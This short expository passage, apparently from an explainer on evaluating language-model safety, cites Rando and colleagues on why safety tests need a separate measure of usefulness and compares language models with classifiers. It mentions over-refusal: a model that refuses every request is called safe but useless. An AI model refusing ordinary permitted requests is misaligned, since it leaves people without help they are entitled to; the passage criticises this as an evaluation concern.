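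Rando and colleagues also note that a model that refuses every request can be safe but useless, much like a classifier that gives every input the same label. Safety tests therefore need a separate test of usefulness, which is harder to measure than accuracy because people use language models for an open-ended range of tasks. The definitions for classifiers still apply when a language model does a narrow job with known labels, such as sorting spam.
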